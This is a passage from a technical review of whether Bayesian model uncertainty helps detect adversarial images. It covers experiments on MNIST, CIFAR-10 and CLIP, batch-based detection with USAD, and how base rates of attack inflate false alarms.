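| Dataset | Training | Accuracy, natural images | Accuracy under PGD | Selective accuracy, PGD | Selective accuracy, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST | Dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
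| MNIST | Variational (weights) | 99.2% | 0.6% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| MNIST | Variational (functions) | 99.3% | 0.6% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.3% | 1.1% | – | – |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 92.3% | 6.7% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| FashionMNIST | Ordinary | 92.3% | 8.0% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 94.1% | 4.2% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational (functions) | 93.5% | 5.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |
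| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.5% | 4.7% | – | – |

Feng and colleagues found that Bayesian networks were no more accurate under attack than ordinary ones. Their changes to MNIST images were three times as large as those Carbone and colleagues had used, but they also found no significant difference with smaller changes.

PGD usually made attacked images look more certain than natural ones, although it didn't target uncertainty. It pushes the averaged prediction towards a confident wrong answer, which lowers predictive entropy. FGSM was much less successful at this, and selective accuracy under it stayed between 62% and 89%, so a test using only FGSM would have made the detectors look useful.

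HMC on MNIST is an exception to the researchers' conclusion that every method failed at detection. Its selective accuracy stayed around 60% even under PGD+, which is much too low for a reliable defence but better than random rejection. On FashionMNIST, it fell below 50%. HMC did better than the approximate methods on both datasets, which fits the view that a more accurate posterior gives more useful uncertainty.

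The last test used images from another dataset. Networks trained on MNIST normally reject clothing images before digits, so their selective accuracy is about 84%. Feng and colleagues this time altered only the clothing images, to lower the networks' uncertainty about them. Selective accuracy fell to 47% for HMC and to between 15% and 20% for the other methods, so most of these networks rejected digits and kept the clothing. On CIFAR-10, it fell to about 15% for all the tested methods, close to the worst possible result.

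### The assumptions that fail

Feng and colleagues dispute the experiments that seemed to support the theory that slopes cancel in the infinite limit, but not the theory itself. Low accuracy under attack doesn't contradict Gal and Smith's theorem either, because accuracy also counts errors made with low confidence, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

The detection results are more relevant to that theorem. On CIFAR-10, most attacked images had lower uncertainty than natural ones, so the networks were often confident and wrong, which violates the uncertainty condition. For dropout, a likely cause is a poor approximation of the posterior, given the holes in its uncertainty. Even an exact posterior could violate the condition if the prior were unsuitable, as with a Gaussian process whose length scale is too long. These networks surely also lacked some of their data's invariances, but under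 the theorem that leads to unnecessary rejections, not confident errors.

Several unmet assumptions could explain why the cancellation theorem didn't protect the HMC network. The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network and an exact posterior, but this network had only about 100,000 weights, and HMC produces a limited number of samples from the posterior. Even if both assumptions held, the network would be protected only in directions in which the training images don't vary. On MNIST, these include background pixels that are blank in every training image. The attacks could also change all the other pixels, which the theorem doesn't cover.

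Researchers could find out which assumption matters by attacking the same HMC network twice, once changing only the always-blank pixels and once changing only the rest. If only the second attack worked, the theorem's limited range of directions would explain the failure. If both worked, the cause would be the finite width or the approximate posterior, and repeating the attack on the matching Gaussian process would remove both possible causes.

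It is also unknown whether HMC would protect larger networks better. Feng and colleagues could not train any with HMC because that would have required a supercomputer.

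## Rejecting uncertain inputs as a defence

A system that measures its uncertainty can decline to answer when that uncertainty exceeds a threshold. This protects it only if it is more uncertain about adversarial inputs than about natural ones. Experiments from 2017 and 2018 suggested that this is often the case, but most of the Bayesian networks that Feng and colleagues attacked were more confident about the attacked images. The uncertainty depends largely on how far an attack moves the image past the boundary between classes, and on whether the attacker also tries to keep the uncertainty low.

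### Dropout variance and density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) tested an early detector of this kind in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. They ran each image through a dropout network 50 times and used the variance of the outputs, averaged over the classes, as their measure of uncertainty. They added a second measure, density, which shows how close the image is to the training images of the class that the network assigns to it:

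$$\hat K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|^2}{b^2}\right).$$

Here $X_t$ contains the training images of the assigned class, $\phi(x)$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer for image $x$, and $b$ sets how quickly similarity decreases with distance.

The researchers assumed that an attack pushes an image off the surface where natural images lie. If the image is far from the natural images of its new class, its density is low. If it is close to them, its density may look normal, and the researchers expected to detect it from the model's uncertainty instead.

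The researchers combined the two measures using logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The resulting detector's score, the chance that it ranks an adversarial image above a non-adversarial one, was 92.6% on MNIST, 90.2% on SVHN and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. Half of the non-adversarial images contained random changes of about the same size as the attacks, so the detector couldn't succeed just by separating altered images from unaltered ones. But the researchers trained and tested it on images from the same attacks, and a defender can't count on knowing which attack will be used.

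Those scores are for uncertainty and density together. How often an attacked image was more uncertain than its original shows what uncertainty contributes. The table includes two versions of an attack that takes many small steps. One stops as soon as the label changes, and the other continues well past that point. JSMA and the Carlini–Wagner attack, as used here, change a limited number of pixels by a large amount.

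| Attack | More uncertain than the original, MNIST | More uncertain than the original, CIFAR-10 | Lower density than the original, CIFAR-10 | Combined detection score, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 92.2% | 74.7% | 70.1% | 72.2% |
| Small steps, stopping at the boundary | 99.2% | 83.4% | 76.4% | 81.1% |
| Small steps, continuing past it | 60.7% | 4.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 93.5% | 91.5% | 91.5% |
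| Carlini–Wagner | 98.5% | 92.9% | 92.4% | 92.2% |

Feinman and colleagues conclude that both measures are reliable signs of an attack. The third row contradicts this for uncertainty. When the attack continued past the boundary on CIFAR-10, 96% of the attacked images were no more uncertain than their originals. The combined detector still did better on this attack than on any other, so its success there can't have come from high uncertainty.

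### Why it matters how far an attack goes

The detector measures the variance of probabilities, which depends on both how much the models disagree and how close the image is to the boundary. Suppose two models give scores that always differ by 1, and the logistic function turns each score into the probability of the correct class. An attack lowers both scores by the same amount.

| Stage of the attack | Scores | Probabilities of the correct class | Variance of the probabilities |
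|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 5.5 and 4.5 | 0.996 and 0.989 | 0.000012 |
| At the boundary | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.622 and 0.378 | 0.015 |
| Far past the boundary | −9.5 and −10.5 | 0.00007 and 0.00003 | 0.0000000006 |

The variance of the scores is 0.25 in every row. The variance of the probabilities rises more than a thousandfold as the image reaches the boundary, then falls far below its original level. Rejecting inputs whose probabilities have high variance would therefore stop an attack that ends at the boundary, but not one that continues further in the same direction.

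More generally, if the models' average probability for a class is $\bar p$, the variance can't exceed $\bar p(1 - \bar p)$. This limit is 0.25 when the average is 0.5 and 0.0099 when the average is 0.99. Any attack that makes the averaged prediction very confident therefore forces down the variance, as it does the mutual information. This could explain the third row of Feinman and colleagues' results, although they didn't test it.

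A detector could instead use the variance of the scores, which doesn't shrink in this way. But an attack can change the label by moving the average score without changing the variance, as in the example here.

### Harmless images that set off the alarm

Smith and Gal compared measures of uncertainty on two kinds of blends of MNIST digits. For the first, they averaged the pixels of two digits, which gives something like a double exposure that doesn't resemble any single digit. For the second, they used an autoencoder to compress the two digits, averaged the compressed versions, and turned the result back into an image. This gives a plausible but ambiguous digit between the two originals.

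Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of blend, wherever the class was unclear. Mutual information stayed roughly constant along the path of ambiguous digits but peaked clearly on the double exposures. The same difference appeared in the midpoints of 3,000 random pairs of digits.

Mutual information is therefore the better choice for a user who doesn't want to reject ambiguous handwriting. But the double exposures, which nobody designed to fool the network, also raise mutual information, as Smith and Gal expect adversarial images to. A high value suggests that an image is unlike the training data, and a dirty lens or a new kind of object could cause that as easily as an attack.

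Smith and Gal then tested detection on photographs of cats and dogs. They mixed attacked photographs with natural ones and noisy copies, and calculated how well each measure separated the attacked images from the rest. The third attack in the table won the 2017 competition. The figures are for the smaller of the two attack sizes they tried.

| Attack on the dropout network | Labels changed | Detection score, predictive entropy | Detection score, mutual information |
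|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps | 90.0% | 7.1% | 72.8% |
| One step | 56.3% | 42.6% | 55.7% |
| Competition winner | 91.7% | 4.8% | 65.7% |

An entropy score of 7.1% means a natural or noisy photograph had higher entropy than an attacked one about 93% of the time. A threshold on entropy would have mostly rejected harmless photographs and let the attacked ones through.

The attacked images had lower entropy but higher mutual information, which can happen when an attack makes the models more confident on average but not equally confident. For example, suppose two models both give an ambiguous natural photograph a 0.7 probability of being a cat. The entropy is 0.88 bits and the mutual information is zero. If the models give an attacked photograph probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9, the entropy is 0.29 bits and the mutual information is 0.05 bits.

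These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because Feng and colleagues later found errors in the experiment, and the advantage of mutual information disappeared once they corrected them. Smith and Gal's conclusion that dropout networks are harder to attack also fits poorly with their own attack success rates, since the small-step attack changed 90.0% of the labels with dropout on and 75.7% with it off.

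### Attackers who know about the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that adaptive attacks, which take the detector into account, could defeat such detectors. Smith and Gal describe the dropout method as a "partial exception" in that survey, where all the other defences failed. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) likewise cites the survey as evidence that uncertainty combined with density was the most robust of ten defences, but a defence could rank first without being very robust, since the other nine failed.

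*The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (Grosse, Smith and colleagues, 2018) shows that a model can be wrong with low uncertainty even when its posterior is much better behaved than dropout's. The researchers looked for altered inputs that a Gaussian process classifier would misclassify with high confidence, while being no more uncertain about them than about the originals. They used five two-class tasks: telling spam from legitimate email, 1s from 9s, 3s from 8s, trousers from ankle boots, and sandals from sneakers.

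They found such inputs in every case. The confidence was typically about 0.948, just below their target of 0.95. Almost all the altered images looked similar to their originals, although the changes were fairly large for trousers and ankle boots.

The attacker needed only slightly larger changes to the inputs to achieve low uncertainty as well as high confidence. On the 3s and 8s, the average change per pixel was 0.029 for high confidence alone and 0.030 with the limit on uncertainty. On the 1s and 9s, it was 0.053 in both cases, and on the emails the average change per variable rose from 0.006 to 0.008. These small differences are less surprising given that high variance makes a confident wrong answer harder to obtain, so requiring high confidence already favours low variance.

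Grosse and colleagues also tested the altered inputs on Bayesian neural networks, which had not been used to create those inputs. The networks misclassified many of them, often with high confidence and low uncertainty. Their uncertainty was also high for some of the inputs that they classified correctly, which reversed the usual relationship between uncertainty and error.

The same networks did much better on images from an attack on an ordinary network, classifying between about half and more than 90% of them correctly. They were also generally more uncertain about the ones they got wrong. Someone who tested the defence only with attacks on ordinary networks would have concluded that it worked.

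The Gaussian process result shows that adversarial inputs don't always look uncertain, even when the model is small and its uncertainty changes smoothly. Grosse and colleagues conclude more broadly that uncertainty measures can't serve as a defence, but their evidence comes from two-class tasks and a Gaussian process optimised on only 750 examples. Feng and colleagues' experiments give more direct evidence of how often an attacker would succeed against a larger Bayesian network.

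### Raising uncertainty and lowering it

A detector that rejects uncertain inputs gives attackers a second way to make the system fail, because they can make it reject natural inputs. For example, a mail-sorting machine that sends half the post to a human clerk has failed, even if it never misreads an address.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) studied both directions in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*. They used variational inference to train a small Bayesian network, with two hidden layers of ten units each, on MNIST. For foreign images, they used notMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in the same format. Before any attack, predictive entropy was low for the digits and high for the letters.

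Changes with a total length of 0.5 raised the entropy of the digits enough to make the network nearly useless for telling digits from letters. Lowering the entropy of the letters took stronger changes, although a length of 0.5 still removed most of the difference between the two datasets. When the researchers kept only the images with the lowest entropy, accuracy on those images fell sharply after the attack, whatever share they kept.

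The difference in difficulty is less reassuring than it might seem. An attacker who wants the model to accept a letter must lower a high uncertainty, but one who wants it to misread a digit starts from an image with low uncertainty and only needs the altered image to have low uncertainty too.

Lowering the entropy far enough must also lower the mutual information, but raising the entropy need not raise the mutual information. If an attack made every network in the posterior give all ten classes the same probability, the mutual information would be zero, so a detector based on it would accept the image even though the classifier's prediction favoured no class.

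Uncertainty was much harder to manipulate in a simpler regression model. Arce and colleagues fitted a Bayesian linear model with two input variables and tried to make its predictions four times as variable. They used only ten training points because, with many points, almost all of the predictive uncertainty comes from noise in the targets, which changing the input can't affect. Even with ten points, moving an input by a distance of 1 was not enough when it started among the training data. Doubling the variance would have required moving it well outside them. The digits may have been easier to disturb because images can be changed in far more directions than this model's inputs.

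Keeping the model secret gives only modest protection. In a separate test on a Bayesian network that predicts wine quality, Arce and colleagues found that attackers who didn't know the network's architecture did nearly as well as those with full knowledge. Attackers with a third of the training data did somewhat worse when targeting a single prediction, but they still moved it much of the way towards their target.

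### Testing a batch instead of a single input

The most encouraging recent results come from *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026), whose method judges batches of images rather than single inputs. It compares each incoming batch with a reference set of clean images to test whether both could have come from the same source. If not, it raises an alarm about the whole batch.

USAD, short for Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection, combines two statistics, both computed from the features in a classifier's second-to-last layer. The first compares how widely the features are spread across the images. With the Gaussian kernel that Zhou and colleagues use, an image's similarity to itself is 1, so the spread of a set of images is

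$$V = 1 - (\text{average similarity between pairs of different images}).$$

The statistic is the squared difference between the batch's $V$ and the reference set's. If the average similarity is 0.7 in the reference set and 0.6 in the batch, the spreads $V$ are 0.3 and 0.4, and the statistic is 0.01. Squaring removes the sign of the difference, so a batch is suspicious if its features are either unusually spread out or unusually clustered.

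For the second statistic, the method adds faint random noise to each image 200 times, records how the features vary, and compares the pattern of variation in the batch with that in the reference set. Zhou and colleagues expect adversarial images to respond less stably to the noise because they often lie near a boundary.

To set the threshold, the method pools the two sets of images, splits them at random many times, and recalculates the combined statistic for each split. It raises an alarm if the value for the real split is higher than 95% of the values for the random splits. This limits false alarms to about 5% of clean batches, whatever the distribution of the features.

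The table shows USAD's power, the share of fully adversarial batches it detected, for batches of 50 CIFAR-10 images. AutoAttack is a standard combination of several attacks.

| Attack | Changes up to 1/255 | Up to 2/255 | Up to 4/255 | Up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 29.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Basic iterative method | 21.9% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 52.8% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% |
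| FGSM | 81.0% | 84.2% | 98.7% | 100% |
| PGD | 66.3% | 92.5% | 100% | 100% |

Detection was perfect at a perturbation size of 8/255, which researchers use most often on CIFAR-10, but at 1/255 the method missed most batches from two of the five attacks.

Zhou and colleagues tested adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the detector as well as the classifier. With changes of up to 4/255, USAD's power fell from 100% to 81.8% for batches of ten but was still 99.8% for batches of 20. The spread statistic did much worse on its own. An attack designed for it cut its power from 100% to 18.6% for batches of ten and to 61.4% for batches of 50. The noise statistic's power started lower, at 48.6% for batches of ten, but fell only to 38.8%.

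These results against adaptive attacks are better than those of the earlier detectors, but the attacks may have been too weak to show the worst case. Zhou and colleagues report five steps for their iterative attacks, whereas Feng and colleagues used 40 on MNIST, plus another 40 to lower the uncertainty. An attacker who has to both fool the classifier and evade the detector would probably benefit from more steps.

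Mixing clean images into the batch also makes an attack harder to detect. With batches of 50 and changes of up to 4/255, USAD detected every batch that was at least 60% adversarial. Its power was 90.0% when 40% of the images were adversarial and 35.0% when 20% were. At 20%, the spread statistic alone did better, with a power of 77.8%.

USAD shows that attacks leave statistical traces in a network's features, and that these traces become clearer when many attacked images arrive together. It doesn't show that adversarial images have high model uncertainty. Its network has one fixed set of weights, so there is no posterior and no disagreement between models to measure. USAD uses "uncertainty" to mean the variation between different images, or one network's response to noise.

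Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless change in the source of the images could also set off the alarm, and that the guarantee on false alarms applies to batches, not single images. They suggest using their statistics to rank the images in a suspicious batch, but the ranking has no guarantee. They explain their choice of batches by citing a result by Tramèr (2022) that detecting single adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. If so, building such a detector is not an easy alternative to building a robust classifier.

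### Large pretrained models

The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 used fairly small networks trained for a single task. CLIP is a much larger model, trained on image–caption pairs. It classifies an image by comparing it with a caption for each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and choosing the most similar caption.

Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025) examined CLIP's uncertainty under attack in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*. On CIFAR-10, they found that changes of up to 1/255 per pixel caused errors and tended to make CLIP less uncertain than it was about the original images. They saw the same trend on multiple other datasets.

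Their uncertainty measure suggests one reason. They convert the similarity $s_k$ between the image and the caption for class $k$ into evidence, $\alpha_k = \exp((s_k + 1)/0.07)$. They call $C/(\alpha_0 + C)$ epistemic uncertainty, where $C$ is the number of classes and $\alpha_0$ is the total evidence. The total goes up whenever the image moves closer to a caption, whether or not the caption is right.

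For example, suppose there are ten classes, and the image's similarity is 0.25 to the correct caption and 0.20 to each of the other nine. An attack lowers the similarity to the correct caption to 0.20 and raises the similarity to a wrong one to 0.35. The total evidence increases by 59%, so the uncertainty falls by about 37%, and the probability of CLIP's chosen class rises from 18% to 49% although the choice is now wrong. An attack that moved the image away from the correct caption without moving it towards another would reduce the evidence and increase the uncertainty.

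Like USAD's statistics, this measure comes from one network with fixed weights, so we can't infer from CLIP's false confidence how an ensemble of such models would behave.

To correct the problem, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on attacked images. They trained it to preserve the image's similarities to all the captions and the total amount of evidence, instead of only pulling the image back towards the correct caption. They report that the model was then more uncertain on harder inputs and that its robustness was competitive with other methods. The original model lacked this useful uncertainty, which came from the adversarial training.

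In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) observe that an attacked image can keep a plausible confidence and plausible similarities to the captions, so the final output may not reveal the attack. Their detector instead records how CLIP-style models respond to a broad set of general captions unrelated to the classes. Its checks include how far the responses are from those for clean images, whether related captions get similar responses, and how much a slight transformation of the image changes the responses.

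They report that the detector performed strongly on attacks it was trained on and also caught a substantial share of attacks it had not seen. Like Feinman and colleagues' detector, it learns from examples of attacks and compares each image with clean ones. Such detectors use a measure of uncertainty as only one of many signals, or don't use one at all.

### What a flagged input is worth

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector flags 90% of adversarial inputs and 5% of natural ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it would flag on average 90 adversarial inputs and 4,995 natural ones, so about 98% of the flagged inputs would be false alarms.

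| | Adversarial | Natural | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Accepted | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged inputs, or about 1.8%, are adversarial. A person who reviewed them all would look at 56 inputs on average for each attack found. For half of the flagged inputs to be adversarial, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09% while the detection rate stayed the same.

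In practice, a stricter threshold catches fewer adversarial inputs. If the detector's outputs were normally distributed with the same spread for natural and adversarial inputs, 90% detection at 5% false alarms would correspond to a detection score of about 98%. Cutting false alarms to 0.09% would reduce detection to about 42%.

Under the same assumption, Feinman and colleagues' overall scores correspond to detecting 66% of attacks on MNIST, 57% on SVHN and 44% on CIFAR-10 at a false alarm rate of 5%. These conversions are rough because real scores are not exactly normal, but they show that a detector with an overall score above 85% can still miss many attacks.

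Whether the false alarms matter depends on what the system does with a flagged input. If it blocks the sender's account, being wrong about 98% of flagged inputs is unacceptable. If it only asks for another photograph, a 5% rejection rate may be tolerable, and about 1 in 9,500 accepted inputs is adversarial instead of 1 in 1,000. Many of the rejected natural inputs may also be ones the classifier would have got wrong, so rejecting uncertain inputs can be worthwhile even without attacks.

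Testing images in batches doesn't avoid the problem of rare attacks. If 1 in 1,000 images is adversarial, about 95% of batches of 50 contain no adversarial image, and most of the others contain exactly one, which is 2% of the batch. USAD's power fell to 35% even when 20% of the batch was adversarial. The test is suited to detecting an attacker who sends many altered images in a short time, not one who needs only a single image to get through.

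The example also assumes a fixed 90% detection rate, but an attacker can choose which inputs to send and how often. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of getting past the detector, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within seven attempts. If adaptive attacks made adversarial inputs look as certain as natural ones, the detector would flag only 5 of the 100. About 0.1% of flagged inputs would then be adversarial, the same proportion as among all inputs, so a flag would not help identify attacks.
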